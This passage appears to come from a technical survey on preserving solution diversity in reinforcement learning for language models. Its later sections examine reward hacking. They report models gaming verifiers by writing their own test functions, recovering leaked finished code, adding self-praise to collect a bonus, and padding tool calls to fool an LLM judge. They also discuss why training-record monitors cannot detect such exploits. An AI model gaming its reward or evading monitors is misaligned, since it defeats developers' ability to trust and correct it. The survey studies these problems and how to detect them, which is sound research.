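$$L=(1-\mu)\,L_{\text{GRPO}}+\mu\,L_{\text{replay}},\qquad L_{\text{replay}}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{E}}\frac{\log\pi(y\mid x)}{|y|},$$

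with μ = 0.05. The replay loss is low when the policy π gives the archived query y a high probability for question x. Dividing by the length |y| stops long queries from dominating. Each of the 100 training steps used 128 archived queries, so each query came up eight or nine times on average. After training, the policy answers without access to the archive.

The table gives results on 1,534 BIRD questions outside the training set, with 128 samples per question. U@128 is the number of distinct correct modes among a question's 128 samples.

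| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@128 | U@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52–56% | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| MaxRL | 52–56% | 73.7% | 6.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the archive, then GRPO | 56.9% | 68.5% | 3.0 |
| GRPO with replay of ordinary correct samples | 51.7% | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| GRPO with replay of the archive (EliteReplay) | 52.5% | 74.8% | 9.1 |

EliteReplay leads MaxRL in pass@128 by 1.1 percentage points, but each figure has a margin of error of about 2.2 points from the choice of questions alone. Its lead in distinct modes is much larger, and accuracy can't explain it because all the methods have similar pass@1. On BIRD, EliteReplay also kept 62% of the starting model's modes, while GRPO, MaxRL and two other methods kept 34% to 39%. On Spider, a benchmark whose databases weren't in the training data, it kept 60% and the others kept 30% to 37%. To tell how much of the missing 38% on BIRD is a real loss,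 one would need to know how many of the starting model's modes reappear in a second sample from the same model.

Most of the gain in distinct modes came from replay. Replaying 1,500 correct queries drawn from the starting model by ordinary sampling raised the number of distinct modes (U@128) from 3.0 to 7.4. Replacing them with queries from the quality-diversity search added another 1.7. Timing mattered more than the choice of queries, because a model trained on the archive only before GRPO ended up with 3.0 modes, no better than GRPO alone.

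The additional 1.7 modes also warrant some caution because the syntax-tree rule that Moussa and colleagues used for evaluation shares many features with the descriptor that guided the search, though it doesn't involve the labeler. An archive spread over those features should do well when they are used to count modes. A rule that grouped queries in an unrelated way might show a smaller advantage.

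EliteReplay did not fully prevent narrowing. Its U@k was at least as high as the starting model's up to k = 64, but its pass@1 was about twice as high (52.5% against 25.3%), so it needed about twice as many correct answers to produce a similar number of modes. PCMD, or a count of modes among a fixed number of correct answers, would measure how much narrower it had become.

EliteReplay's clearest practical benefit was on ambiguous questions. For example, one question asks for the average earnings across all poker players, in a database that holds both the individual earnings and a stored average. The AmbiQT test checks whether 128 samples include a correct query for each of the two readings. The starting model covered both readings for 37.0% of questions, EliteReplay for 27.0%, the best of the other trained models for 14.2% and GRPO for 4.2%.

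For some BIRD questions, the models trained without replay settled on an approach that the starting model had rarely used. The equations for a single prompt predict that training will favour the most common approach, so these cases suggest that what the models learned on other questions determined which approach they settled on. Building an archive in advance protects against losing approaches better than guessing which ones are at risk.

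### Storing solutions as training finds them

d'Aliberti and colleagues do without a separate search. Whenever the policy produces a mode for the first time on a training prompt, their method stores that rollout, up to 16 modes per prompt, and never removes it. At each update, the model practises all the stored modes for one prompt with equal weight. They call the method Re:Dr when they add it to Dr.GRPO and Re:Max when they add it to MaxRL. Rewards and advantages stay as they were, so a rare mode earns no bonus when it appears.

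If the buffer for a prompt holds k modes with probabilities p(m), which add up to $P_B$, the average loss over modes splits into

$$-\frac1k\sum_m\log p(m)=-\log P_B+\log k+\text{KL}(U\,\|\,q).$$

Here q is the distribution of probability among the stored modes, and the last term measures how far q is from the even distribution U. Practice therefore rewards both accuracy and evenness. For example, the loss is 1.20 when two stored modes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 when each has a probability of 0.5.

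In the softmax model of a single prompt, the reward moves the logit of mode m at the rate p(m)(1 − P), where p(m) is the mode's probability and P is the accuracy. Replay moves it at a rate proportional to 1/k − p(m), where k is the number of stored modes. If two stored modes have probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 and the accuracy is 0.9, the reward raises the rare mode's logit at 0.001, while replay raises it at 0.49 and lowers the common mode's at 0.39, before the replay rates are multiplied by the replay loss's small weight. A real network shares parameters between modes, and the stored example is only one wording of its mode, so replaying the modes equally often doesn't guarantee equal probabilities.

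The table shows how much replay changed the results on the easiest level of ModeBench, averaged over tasks.

| Model size (parameters) | Re:Dr minus Dr.GRPO: pass@8 | Re:Dr minus Dr.GRPO: PCMD | Re:Max minus MaxRL: pass@8 | Re:Max minus MaxRL: PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | +0.34 | +0.29 | +0.31 | +0.30 |
| 1 billion | +0.44 | +0.27 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| 3 billion | +0.28 | +0.13 | +0.15 | +0.09 |

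Such large gains in accuracy suggest that the runs without replay were learning badly. On the Python task, only 1.5% of the smallest model's groups under Dr.GRPO contained both accepted and rejected rollouts, so nearly all updates lacked a reward signal, which replay supplied. D'Aliberti and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the six of 15 model-task combinations in which the starting model had some success and such mixed groups made up at least 10% of the total. Re:Dr still raised pass@8 by 0.25 and PCMD by 0.14. On two tasks, they also tuned the control for accuracy, and Re:Dr still had the higher PCMD with every seed.

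They tested whether equal weighting matters by comparing it with replaying each mode in proportion to how often the policy had produced it. On the smallest model, equal weighting yielded 0.32 more modes beyond the first among eight samples, with a 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.36. Pass@8 differed by 0.01, but its interval ran from −0.12 to +0.14, so equal weighting could still moderately lower or raise accuracy. The gain in modes came mainly from graph colouring, Countdown and planning.

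RLEP, an existing replay method, also preserves the frequencies of past successes. Its original form draws on a pool collected before training, and for the smallest model that pool held barely more than one mode per prompt. When d'Aliberti and colleagues let the pool grow during training, mean PCMD reached 0.13, compared with 0.004 for Dr.GRPO and 0.37 for Re:Dr. Storing varied successes accounts for about a third of Re:Dr's gain. The rest came with Re:Dr's other differences, which include equal weighting and a replay weight that doesn't shrink as a prompt becomes easy.

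A KL penalty is an alternative to storing solutions, but its success depends on the starting model because it preserves that model's mistakes along with its variety. Replay preserves only accepted rollouts. On the planning task, the starting model already had a PCMD of 0.91, and the strongest penalty tested gave a PCMD of 0.93 and a pass@8 of 0.83, better than Re:Dr's 0.56 and 0.80. On the algebra task, the same penalty gave a pass@8 of only 0.21, compared with 0.82 for Re:Dr. PCMD was low for both, at 0.10 with the penalty and 0.04 with Re:Dr. On graph colouring, no penalty tested matched replay's combination of accuracy and diversity.

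The algebra result also shows the main limit of storing solutions as they appear, which is that replay can't preserve a mode the policy never samples. EliteReplay's directed search addresses that problem, but it requires tens of thousands of extra generations and a labeler.

Both methods depend on a rule that sorts correct solutions into modes during training. On ordinary mathematics problems, where the verifier checks only the final answer, the buffer holds one solution per problem, so replay can't keep a second derivation in use. Replaying that one solution can still keep a problem solvable. Re:Dr raised pass@32 on all six benchmarks tested, for example from 0.55 to 0.62 on OlympiadBench, where the starting model scored 0.63.

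D'Aliberti and colleagues also tested whether the extra modes help when conditions change. They took eight answers from each model, removed one option from the task, such as an ingredient or a colour, and checked the answers again. On all five tasks, models trained with replay were more likely to have a valid answer left.

### Training a population of policies

One can also spread the solutions over several policies, each of which may be narrow. MAP-Elites itself can do this with whole policies as elites, but an archive of thousands of large networks is expensive. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a small population together and reward its members for behaving differently. Their starting point is the objective

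$$S=\sum_n f_n-\sum_{i<j}\sqrt{f_if_j}\;e^{-\lVert b_i-b_j\rVert^2/\ell^2},$$

where $f_n$ is the performance of policy n, $b_n$ is its position in the space of behaviours, and ℓ sets how far apart two policies must be before they stop counting as similar. Two policies with a performance of 0.4 score 0.4 together if they behave identically, like a single policy, and 0.8 if they are far apart.

In the exact gradient of this objective, the weight on a policy's own performance is 1 minus half the number of other equally good policies that behave identically. With five identical policies the weight is −1, so the gradient pushes each one towards worse performance. Hedayatian and colleagues found that these negative weights made training unstable. Their algorithm, RePPO, fixes the weight at 1 and keeps only the part of the remaining gradient that pushes policies to behave differently.

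On simulated robots and Atari games, RePPO combined performance and diversity better than most of the archive-based methods tested. In the game Seaquest, every independently trained policy patrolled near the sea floor. In four of five RePPO runs, the best policy stayed just below the surface and scored higher than all the independently trained policies.

For language models, they trained five adapters (small sets of additional weights) for one shared model on mathematics problems. The descriptor measured how much Python code, explicit checking, mathematical typesetting and list formatting the correct solutions contained.

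| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Vendi score of the five members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Independent | 0.423 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | RePPO | 0.413 | 1.85 |
| Granite 4.1, 3 billion parameters | Independent | 0.560 | 1.03 |
| Granite 4.1, 3 billion parameters | RePPO | 0.550 | 2.57 |

A classifier could tell which member had written a solution about 81% of the time for both RePPO populations, compared with 41% and 53% for independent training and 20% for guessing. But Hedayatian and colleagues acknowledge that the members differ mostly in presentation, not strategy. Under the definition Lee and colleagues gave their annotators, most of this variation would be surface-level diversity.

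These Vendi scores also measure only the differences between members, because each member enters the calculation as a single average. The score could stay the same even if every member had collapsed to one way of solving each problem. A population therefore suits a system that can run all its members and choose among their answers. EliteReplay and Re:Max put the variety into one policy, so a user can get different answers by sampling again.

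### Exploits in the archive

An archive keeps whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong solutions accepted by mistake. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language model agents, describes an attempt to use its verifier as a reward. The agent learned to fill its tool calls with strings of increasingly complex code, which led the language model judging them to accept wrong results. If that run had used an archive, these rollouts would have counted as successes, and they would probably have had their own cell because they look unlike legitimate ones.

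Local competition protects rare honest solutions, but it would also protect such an exploit, because an honest solution in another cell can't displace it. In Re:Max, an exploit found once by chance would stay in the buffer until the end of training, and the model would practise it as often as each honest mode for that prompt. Re:Max tests quality only with the verifier, and d'Aliberti and colleagues warn that an accepted mode may still be risky or costly. Deliberately searching for untried approaches might also turn up exploits that ordinary training would never have sampled.

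EliteReplay favours shorter queries, so it could also replace a correct query with a wrong one. For example, one BIRD question asks for the least common element in non-carcinogenic molecules. A query that leaves out the condition on carcinogenicity would pass if the same element happened to be the rarest in the whole database. Because this query is shorter, it could replace the correct one if both belonged in the same cell. Moussa and colleagues note that their check establishes correctness only on the given database. Running each elite on a second database with different contents would catch many such errors.

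One advantage of completing an archive before training is that people can inspect it. Reading 1,500 short queries is feasible, and removing a bad one has no downside. A buffer that fills during training needs repeated checks. If developers repair the verifier partway through, they also have to run the new version on every stored solution, or the model will keep training on exploits that no longer earn a reward.

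Quality-diversity archives could also catalogue exploits deliberately. The closest published example is *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), which applies MAP-Elites to models that score the steps of a written solution. The search edits a solution in one of five ways, such as adding a confident but unjustified conclusion, padding it with plausible checks or repeating a wrong answer. Each kind of edit has five sizes, giving 25 cells. Each cell keeps the edit that raises the score most, and these edits then serve as training examples for repairing the scoring model. Since the kind of edit is itself the descriptor, a full grid shows that the search has tried every combination on the list, but an exploit of a sixth kind would go unnoticed because it has no cell.

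*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) uses quality-diversity search to build archives of football positions in which a trained agent plays badly, and of prompts that lead language models to produce harmful answers. These archives record failures of a finished model under unusual inputs, not ways of earning an undeserved reward in training. The archive in *DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) grows alongside RLVR, but it contains training problems, not solutions.

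No published study appears to have used a quality-diversity archive to catalogue the exploits available to an agent in its training environment. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit that found many exploits. Three frontier models, instructed to look for exploits, attempted 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work in a command-line terminal. They produced 3,632 rollouts with exploits on 409 of the tasks, or about nine rollouts per affected task. The exploits for a single task varied, so blocking one could leave others open. The paper's method uses repeated rounds of attack and repair, but it has no grid to show which kinds of exploit the attackers had yet to try.

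A grid for this purpose might sort exploits by the check they defeat and the file or tool they use. It would also need a second, stricter test, because the verifier alone can't distinguish exploits from legitimate solutions among the rollouts it accepts. The grid could be tried on the 21 text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026). The designers planted four types of exploit in these games, so researchers could measure what share of them a search finds. Some planted bugs were much easier to find than others of the same type, so one filled cell per type would be weak evidence that the search had found the rest.

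## Telling an exploit from a good solution when behaviour narrows

A policy's behaviour narrows in the same way whether an exploit takes over or the policy settles on one good solution, so a sudden fall in diversity is not enough to identify reward hacking. On ModeBench, where the verifiers leave little room for exploits, the smallest model still lost about 99% of its PCMD. A diversity index can give early warning of reward hacking only if it changes differently in the two cases, and does so before the exploit has spread.

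### How the hacked share grows

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* divides rollouts into correct ones, hacked ones (which the verifier accepts although they fail the task) and rejected ones. The analysis assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct rollout. If p is the acceptance rate and q is the fraction of accepted rollouts that are hacked, correct rollouts make up p(1 − q) of the total. When p rises from 60% to 70% and q rises from 20% to 25%, correct rollouts increase from 48% to 52.5%. If q rises to 40% instead, they fall to 42%. The average reward is the same in both cases where p is 70%, because it depends only on p.

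Whether the hacked share grows depends on three directions in the space of the model's parameters. Let $s_G$ be the gradient of the log-probability that a rollout is correct, and let $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the same for hacked and rejected rollouts. If training follows the exact gradient of the verifier's reward, the hacked share grows if and only if

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0 .$$

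The second term, which the paper calls hack bias, is never negative. It increases with q because exploits contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted rollouts. The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when a change that favours correct rollouts over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct ones. It can also be negative, and by enough to reverse the growth.

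In the softmax model of a single prompt, suppose there are k equally likely correct modes and one exploit, each with its own logit. The leakage is then −1/k and the bias is q(1 + 1/k), so the hacked share grows when q, the exploit's share of accepted rollouts, exceeds 1/(k + 1). This means the exploit has to be more common than each correct mode, as in the earlier equations. The threshold is half of the accepted rollouts with one correct mode and 20% with four. If the correct modes are not equally likely, their Hill number of order 2 replaces k.

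### What the training record cannot reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that no monitor can reliably detect exploits from the training record alone, even if the record includes every prompt, rollout, verdict, parameter, token probability and gradient. The proof compares a training run in which every accepted rollout is correct with one in which some are exploits but the verifier gives the same verdicts. Both runs start from the same parameters and use the same random draws, so they produce the same first rollout, receive the same verdict and make the same update, and this repeats at every later step. Because the two records are identical, a monitor's detection rate in the run with exploits equals its false-alarm rate in the run without them.

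Knowing that exploits exist doesn't tell us which rollouts they are, either. If we divide the accepted rollouts into correct and hacked in any way, then swap the labels, both versions contain exploits and fit the record. A monitor that sees only the record can't distinguish the two versions, so its chances of mislabelling any given accepted rollout in each version add up to 1.

This limit applies to diversity indices. Policy entropy, PCMD, Hill numbers and the Vendi score are all computed from the record, as are the clusters that a fixed judge with a fixed prompt makes from the accepted rollouts. So they are all the same in both worlds at every step of training. Drawing more samples or choosing a better index can't change that.

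An experiment in the same paper shows how closely narrowing onto an exploit can resemble narrowing onto a good solution. A model with half a billion parameters had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a table in the prompt. The verifier checked only the last two of the twelve resulting digits. Each prompt also included a hint that began wrongly but ended correctly, so copying it earned the reward. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of rollouts that exploited the verifier rose from 56% to 98%, and the share of correct rollouts fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. When training also used exact correctness labels, the model ended with 97.2% correct rollouts and 1.7% exploits.

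If each prompt has one correct answer and one hacked answer, these shares give an order-1 effective number of answers that starts at 1.98 for both models. It falls to 1.11 for the model that learned to cheat and 1.09 for the model that learned the task.

Outside knowledge can still help distinguish exploits from good solutions. The theorem rules out a guarantee that would hold for every possible division of accepted rollouts into correct and hacked ones, and any fact about the task excludes some of those divisions. For example, a developer who knows that a solution must not redefine its own tests can search for rollouts that do. Hidden tests and reference solutions also provide such knowledge, as do earlier runs. If diversity had fallen faster in most of the hacked runs that someone had already checked, a fast fall in the next run would be some evidence of an exploit. Whether falling diversity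 is a useful sign therefore depends on how typical runs behave.

### Diversity can rise while an exploit spreads

The table shows calculated values, not measurements, for a prompt with four correct modes and one exploit. It assumes that the correct modes stay as common as one another throughout.

| Hacked share | Order-1 effective number | PCMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | 0.750 |
| 5% | 4.55 | 0.772 |
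| 20% | 5.00 | 0.800 |
| 50% | 4.00 | 0.688 |
| 80% | 2.18 | 0.350 |
| 95% | 1.31 | 0.097 |

At first the exploit adds a fifth way of passing, so diversity rises. The effective number falls back to its starting value only when half the accepted rollouts are exploits, and most of the collapse comes after that. Someone who waited for diversity to fall below its starting value would notice the exploit very late.

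Under the growth condition, an exploit below 20% in the single-prompt softmax model would lose probability to these four modes, so the rise from 4 to 5 would never occur. If an exploit starts out rare and still spreads, something else must be raising its probability, such as updates on other prompts where it is already common.

Splitting the entropy shows where the change comes from. If $H_G$ is the entropy among correct modes and $H_H$ the entropy among exploits, the entropy over all accepted rollouts is

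$$H=H_b(q)+(1-q)\,H_G+q\,H_H ,$$

where the coin entropy $H_b(q)$ measures uncertainty about whether an accepted rollout is correct or hacked. The other two terms are the varieties within each group, weighted by the group's share.

| Policy | Between groups | Within correct | Within exploits | Total | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal correct modes | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 4.00 |
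| The same four, plus one exploit at 95% | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| The same four, plus a fifth correct mode at 95% | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Four equal exploits and nothing else | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 4.00 |

The two collapsed policies have the same total diversity, although one is almost always wrong and the other is always right. The last policy has lost every correct solution but is exactly as diverse as the first. With one correct mode and one exploit, diversity would peak at a hacked share of 50%. More generally, diversity peaks when the hacked share equals the effective number of exploits divided by the sum of the effective numbers of exploits and correct solutions.

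Agents do find several exploits for one kind of task. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 27 billion parameters on a mixture of tasks, including adding a feature to an existing code base. Some agents obtained their reward on this task by recovering a leaked copy of the finished code from build directories, stray source copies, package archives and software caches. In one early run, this happened in 12.33% of all rollouts on the task and 42.84% of the rewarded ones. If a single exploit had a 42.84% share in the worked example, the effective number would be about 4.4, still above its starting value.

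Policy entropy could not reliably distinguish exploits from good solutions in that work either, because it also fell in healthy training. When Zhang and colleagues mixed all task types in every update, entropy declined while the reward on office tasks stayed stable. When they alternated between task types, entropy peaked at step 16 and then dropped sharply, and the reward on office tasks was zero by step 25. This failure was caused by a breakdown in the agent's use of tools, not by an exploit.

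### When exploits take over

Two studies identify when hacking takes over during training precisely enough to show how much warning an index would have to give. Both treat the onset of hacking as the training step at which it first passes a threshold, but they define the threshold differently.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 GRPO runs on programming problems, using models with 0.6 billion and four billion parameters. In 305 of the runs, the prompt names a function, `run_tests()`, that will evaluate the solution, but doesn't show its code. A model can write its own version, and the loophole gives it full reward if that version passes. In the other 20 runs, code that passes only the examples in the prompt earns full reward. Onset is the first step at which at least half of all sampled rollouts hack. If the verifier accepts these rollouts, the hacked share at onset is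 at least 50%. In the worked example, the effective number has only just returned to its starting value when the hacked share reaches 50%.

The rate of hacking before training did not determine the onset, since a policy that hacked more often at the start could take much longer to reach the threshold than one that rarely hacked. For the same starting policy, the onset also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts per prompt. The onset came earlier with easy problems first than with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems then come late in training, when correct rollouts are rare and compete only weakly with an exploit the model has already learned.

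Their plots also show that more rollouts per prompt can make the onset earlier. They explain that a larger group of rollouts is more likely to contain a rare exploit. An exploit with a 1% chance per rollout appears in 15% of groups of 16 and 47% of groups of 64. The same arithmetic applies to a rare correct solution, so a larger group helps any rare behaviour that can spread once training finds it.

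SimHack is a simulator that predicts the onset of hacking without running the training. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities of correct, hacked and other rollouts. It uses a few real runs to estimate how reinforcing a behaviour on one prompt changes behaviour on the rest. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, Deng and colleagues predicted the median onset for eight training recipes on the larger model with an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for predictions from five real runs of each recipe. Both methods had zero error for one recipe, probably because no run reached the threshold and the study records the final step as the onset for such runs. Without that recipe, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%.

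The simulator needs a label for every rollout but no diversity index. The labels come from hidden tests and a check for tampering, which supply the kind of outside knowledge the theorem requires. The simulator's estimates also suggest how rare exploits spread. In the runs with visible examples, programs that were simply wrong but passed the examples were fairly common at first, and programs that stored the expected answers were much rarer, yet the stored answers came to dominate. By the simulator's estimates, the strongest influence on other prompts came from a problem about colouring a grid, where a sampled program returned stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for all the others.

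The other study, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), deliberately built an exploit into the reward. It used training in which a language model, rather than a verifier, scores each response against written criteria. In its environment, CHERRL, the reward is this judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature, which is a set of words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The environment records the first judge's score separately, so researchers can see when the reward rises without any improvement in the response.

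For each of the four features, they trained a four-billion-parameter model on two datasets, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. An exploit counts as having begun when two signals pass their thresholds together: the gap between the reward and the ordinary score, and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature. The reference onset is the step that most of 12 pairs of thresholds agree on. It ranged from step 68, for blessings in answers to medical questions, to step 478, for self-praise in a set of instruction-following tasks. In the run that rewarded a format, the thresholds placed the onset between step 301 and step 443, so the timing depends partly on how onset is defined.

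Features that tended to accompany good responses in the first 60 steps were exploited sooner. The rank correlation between the strength of that association and when exploitation began is about −0.83, though six runs are too few to establish much. In five of the six runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset, although it is unclear from the paper whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. The exception was the run in which the feature was the format, which the untrained model could produce on request only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

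An index gives little warning when an exploit takes over quickly, and it may miss self-praise because self-praise doesn't change the approach to a task. A sorting rule that ignores wording would put responses with and without self-praise in the same mode, so PCMD under that rule could stay constant while the exploit spread to every response. A measure based on wording might detect the change, but it would also respond to harmless changes of style.

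Wang and colleagues also tested whether a language-model agent could use the training logs to find when an exploit began. The agent was given the prompts, responses, criteria and rewards, but not the ordinary scores or the planted feature. It compared early and late responses, proposed a shortcut, measured how often the shortcut occurred, and then narrowed down the step at which it became established. Its best version missed the reference onset by 20 steps on average, with most of the error coming from the format run. Two monitors that read each step in isolation raised no alarm in three of the six runs. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent could use the language model's prior knowledge of what a good medical answer looks like. All six logs contained an exploit, however, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would report an exploit in a clean run.

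### A claimed link between low entropy and hacking

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that low entropy makes a policy more prone to hacking. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model using DPO at three values of β, the setting that controls how close the model stays to its starting point. They then trained each version further against the average score of three learned reward models, and measured true performance by accuracy on school-level word problems. Their measure of hacking damage rose with β, from 31 to 43 to 146. They argue that a large β reduces the policy's entropy, which narrows its responses and steers training towards the reward models' blind spots.

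The measurements don't support this chain. Before the second stage, the three versions had almost the same entropy, between about 0.81 and 0.82, and a difference of 0.01 changes the effective number of next tokens by only 1%. During the second stage, the version with the most damage gained a little entropy and the version with the least damage lost a little. The paper states a theorem that entropy can't rise as β increases, but its appendix derives that entropy can't fall. β also sets the strength of a penalty in the second stage, so the versions differ in more than their starting policies.

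The statistical evidence is equally weak. Three values fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six, so the perfect rank correlation can't be significant at the 5% level, although Sahoo and colleagues report that it is.

The damage figures are also doubtful. The paper calculates damage by dividing the reward models' score and the true accuracy by their starting values, then adding up the gap between them whenever the score is higher. Yet it describes the gap as negative throughout, which would make the damage zero. For the smallest β, the gap reached about minus three million, probably because the starting accuracy was zero. The formula replaces zero with a constant of about 0.00000012, and dividing a later accuracy of 36% by that constant gives three million. It is still unclear whether low-entropy policies hack more, and this experiment gives little evidence either way.

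### Auditing accepted rollouts

Since the missing information is whether accepted rollouts are correct, the direct way to get it is to check some of them. An audit draws accepted rollouts at random and has a person, a hidden set of tests or a stricter checker decide whether each one does the intended job. If none of 60 is an exploit, the 95% upper bound on the hacked share is

$$1-0.05^{1/60}=4.9\% .$$

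Putting an upper bound of 1% on the share of rollouts that are exploits takes about 300 rollouts with no exploits among them. If 6 of 60 sampled rollouts are exploits, the true share is probably between 4% and 20%. These estimates apply to one checkpoint, and the policy may change soon afterwards.

The sample should come from accepted rollouts, because exploits concentrate there. At the rates in Zhang and colleagues' early run, 60 accepted rollouts would contain about 26 exploits, compared with about seven in 60 rollouts drawn from the whole run. The sample should also deliberately include hard prompts, because accepted rollouts come mostly from easy prompts and exploits may not. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, most models hacked more often as the games got harder, for example when a word puzzle allowed fewer guesses.

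Auditors need a written definition of an exploit before they start. Deng and colleagues count a rollout as a hack if it supplies a test function that would pass a trivial wrong program, even when the submitted code solves the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* would count that rollout as correct. Two auditors who each used one of these definitions could report quite different shares of hacked rollouts for the same policy.

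Auditors also miss some exploits, and testing them on planted ones shows roughly how many. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* gives the agent a simulated file system and automatically flags certain actions, such as opening a hidden file that contains the solution. If auditors read a mix of flagged and ordinary rollouts without seeing the flags, the fraction of flagged rollouts they catch estimates their sensitivity. At 80% sensitivity, an audit that finds no exploits in 60 rollouts bounds the hacked share at 6.1%, compared with 4.9% at perfect sensitivity. Real exploits may be harder to recognise than planted ones, so the true bound is probably looser.

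With labels in hand, one can compute the parts of the entropy split separately, or do the same for PCMD. The chance that two accepted rollouts for a prompt share a mode is

$$1-\text{PCMD}=(1-q)^2(1-\text{PCMD}_G)+q^2(1-\text{PCMD}_H),$$

where $\text{PCMD}_G$ is computed among correct rollouts only and $\text{PCMD}_H$ among exploits only, provided that no mode contains both. A fall in total PCMD with $\text{PCMD}_G$ unchanged means that exploits are crowding out a varied set of correct solutions. A fall in $\text{PCMD}_G$ at a hacked share near zero is ordinary narrowing.

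This calculation needs at least two labelled rollouts from a group for each prompt, so an audit that takes one rollout per prompt can estimate q but not the diversity within groups. Labelling modes often takes less work than labelling every rollout. If 64 accepted rollouts fall into five modes, checking three from each takes 15 decisions. This fails if the sorting rule puts exploits and correct solutions in the same mode, which a small random audit of the remaining rollouts would reveal.

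Audit labels can also be used to correct training. In the digit-replacement experiment, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* used them to estimate which change in the parameters would make exploits more likely. It removed the part of that change that would have altered the acceptance rate, then subtracted the rest from each update. With a one-in-four chance of auditing each accepted rollout, this method used an average of 72 audits per run and reached 95.2% correct rollouts, compared with 2.2% for GRPO alone. Subtracting the whole change did equally well by the end, at 96.1%. The audit labels were exact and the prompts were built around one easy exploit, so a real environment would probably need more audits.

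### Comparing with a closed loophole and measuring lead time

Once an audit has found an exploit, the developer can close the loophole and rescore existing rollouts with the repaired verifier. If the old verifier accepted 80% of the rollouts and the repaired one accepts 32%, then 60% of the originally accepted rollouts were hacks, as long as the repair rejects no correct solutions. The repaired verifier will still accept exploits that the repair doesn't cover.

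The other is to train again without the loophole, from the same checkpoint, on the same prompts and for the same number of steps. This control run shows how much diversity the policy loses when there is nothing to exploit. If PCMD falls equally in both runs, the fall is not evidence of the exploit. Wang and colleagues compared performance this way. On an instruction-following benchmark, the model trained without a bonus scored 33.3%, and the three that had learned to exploit a bonus scored between 23.7% and 27.3%. A study of diversity would need several runs of each kind.

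A fair test of a diversity alarm measures its lead time, the number of training steps between the alarm and the onset of hacking. The researcher fixes the thresholds for the alarm and for the onset in advance, applies the alarm to both hacked and control runs, and reports false alarms and missed onsets along with the lead time. Ten control runs without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of 26%, so a few control runs can't show that an alarm is reliable.

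In the worked example, the lead time would be negative. An alarm set to trigger when PCMD falls 10% below its starting value goes off at a hacked share of 52%. An audit of 60 accepted rollouts has a 95% chance of including at least one exploit when the hacked share is only 5% and PCMD is still slightly above its starting value. Given how fast the features spread in CHERRL, audits would have to be well under 100 steps apart to catch exploits this early.

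The index might work better in other cases. If training had already reduced the correct solutions to one mode, a new exploit would raise the effective number from 1 to 1.22 at a hacked share of 5%, and an alarm for unexpected rises could catch it. A rule that reported each new mode, with a person reading the first few examples, could also catch it.

Deng and colleagues' runs would allow a direct test. They recorded every rollout with its label at each step, with at least 16 rollouts per prompt in most runs, and plan to release the data. Anyone could then sort the accepted rollouts into modes, compute PCMD at each step and compare its first clear change with the onset. Their paper reports no diversity index, so how much warning PCMD would have given in these runs is unknown.

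## What happens to exploits when probability is kept on many behaviours

Researchers have proposed several training objectives that keep a policy from concentrating on one solution. These objectives use the verifier to determine which outputs should have probability, so they preserve an exploit that the verifier accepts just as they preserve a correct solution. For each objective, one can calculate the exploit's probability at the optimum.

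Suppose a policy starts training with a probability of 5% on each of four correct modes, 1% on one exploit, and 79% on rejected outputs. The hacked share, which is the exploit's share of accepted rollouts, is then 4.8%. In the softmax model of a single prompt, plain reward maximisation would drive this exploit out, because every correct mode is more common. If the exploit started at 10%, the hacked share would be 33% and the same training would make the exploit take over.

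| Hacked share at the start | Plain reward maximisation | Penalty for leaving the starting model | Equal weight on all accepted modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 0% | 4.8% | 20% |
| 33% | 100% | 33% | 20% |

These end points were calculated for equal rewards, not measured. Objectives that preserve diversity can prevent an exploit from taking over, but they can also keep an exploit that ordinary training would have eliminated.

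### A KL penalty keeps the starting mix

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model, which is normally the policy before training. Training maximises

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has the form that Dang and colleagues used to explain why reinforcement learning doesn't restore lost variety:

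$$G(y)=\frac{1}{\zeta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

with ζ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting G into the objective gives J = β log ζ − β KL(π‖G). Only the last term depends on the policy, and it vanishes only when π equals G, so G is the optimum.

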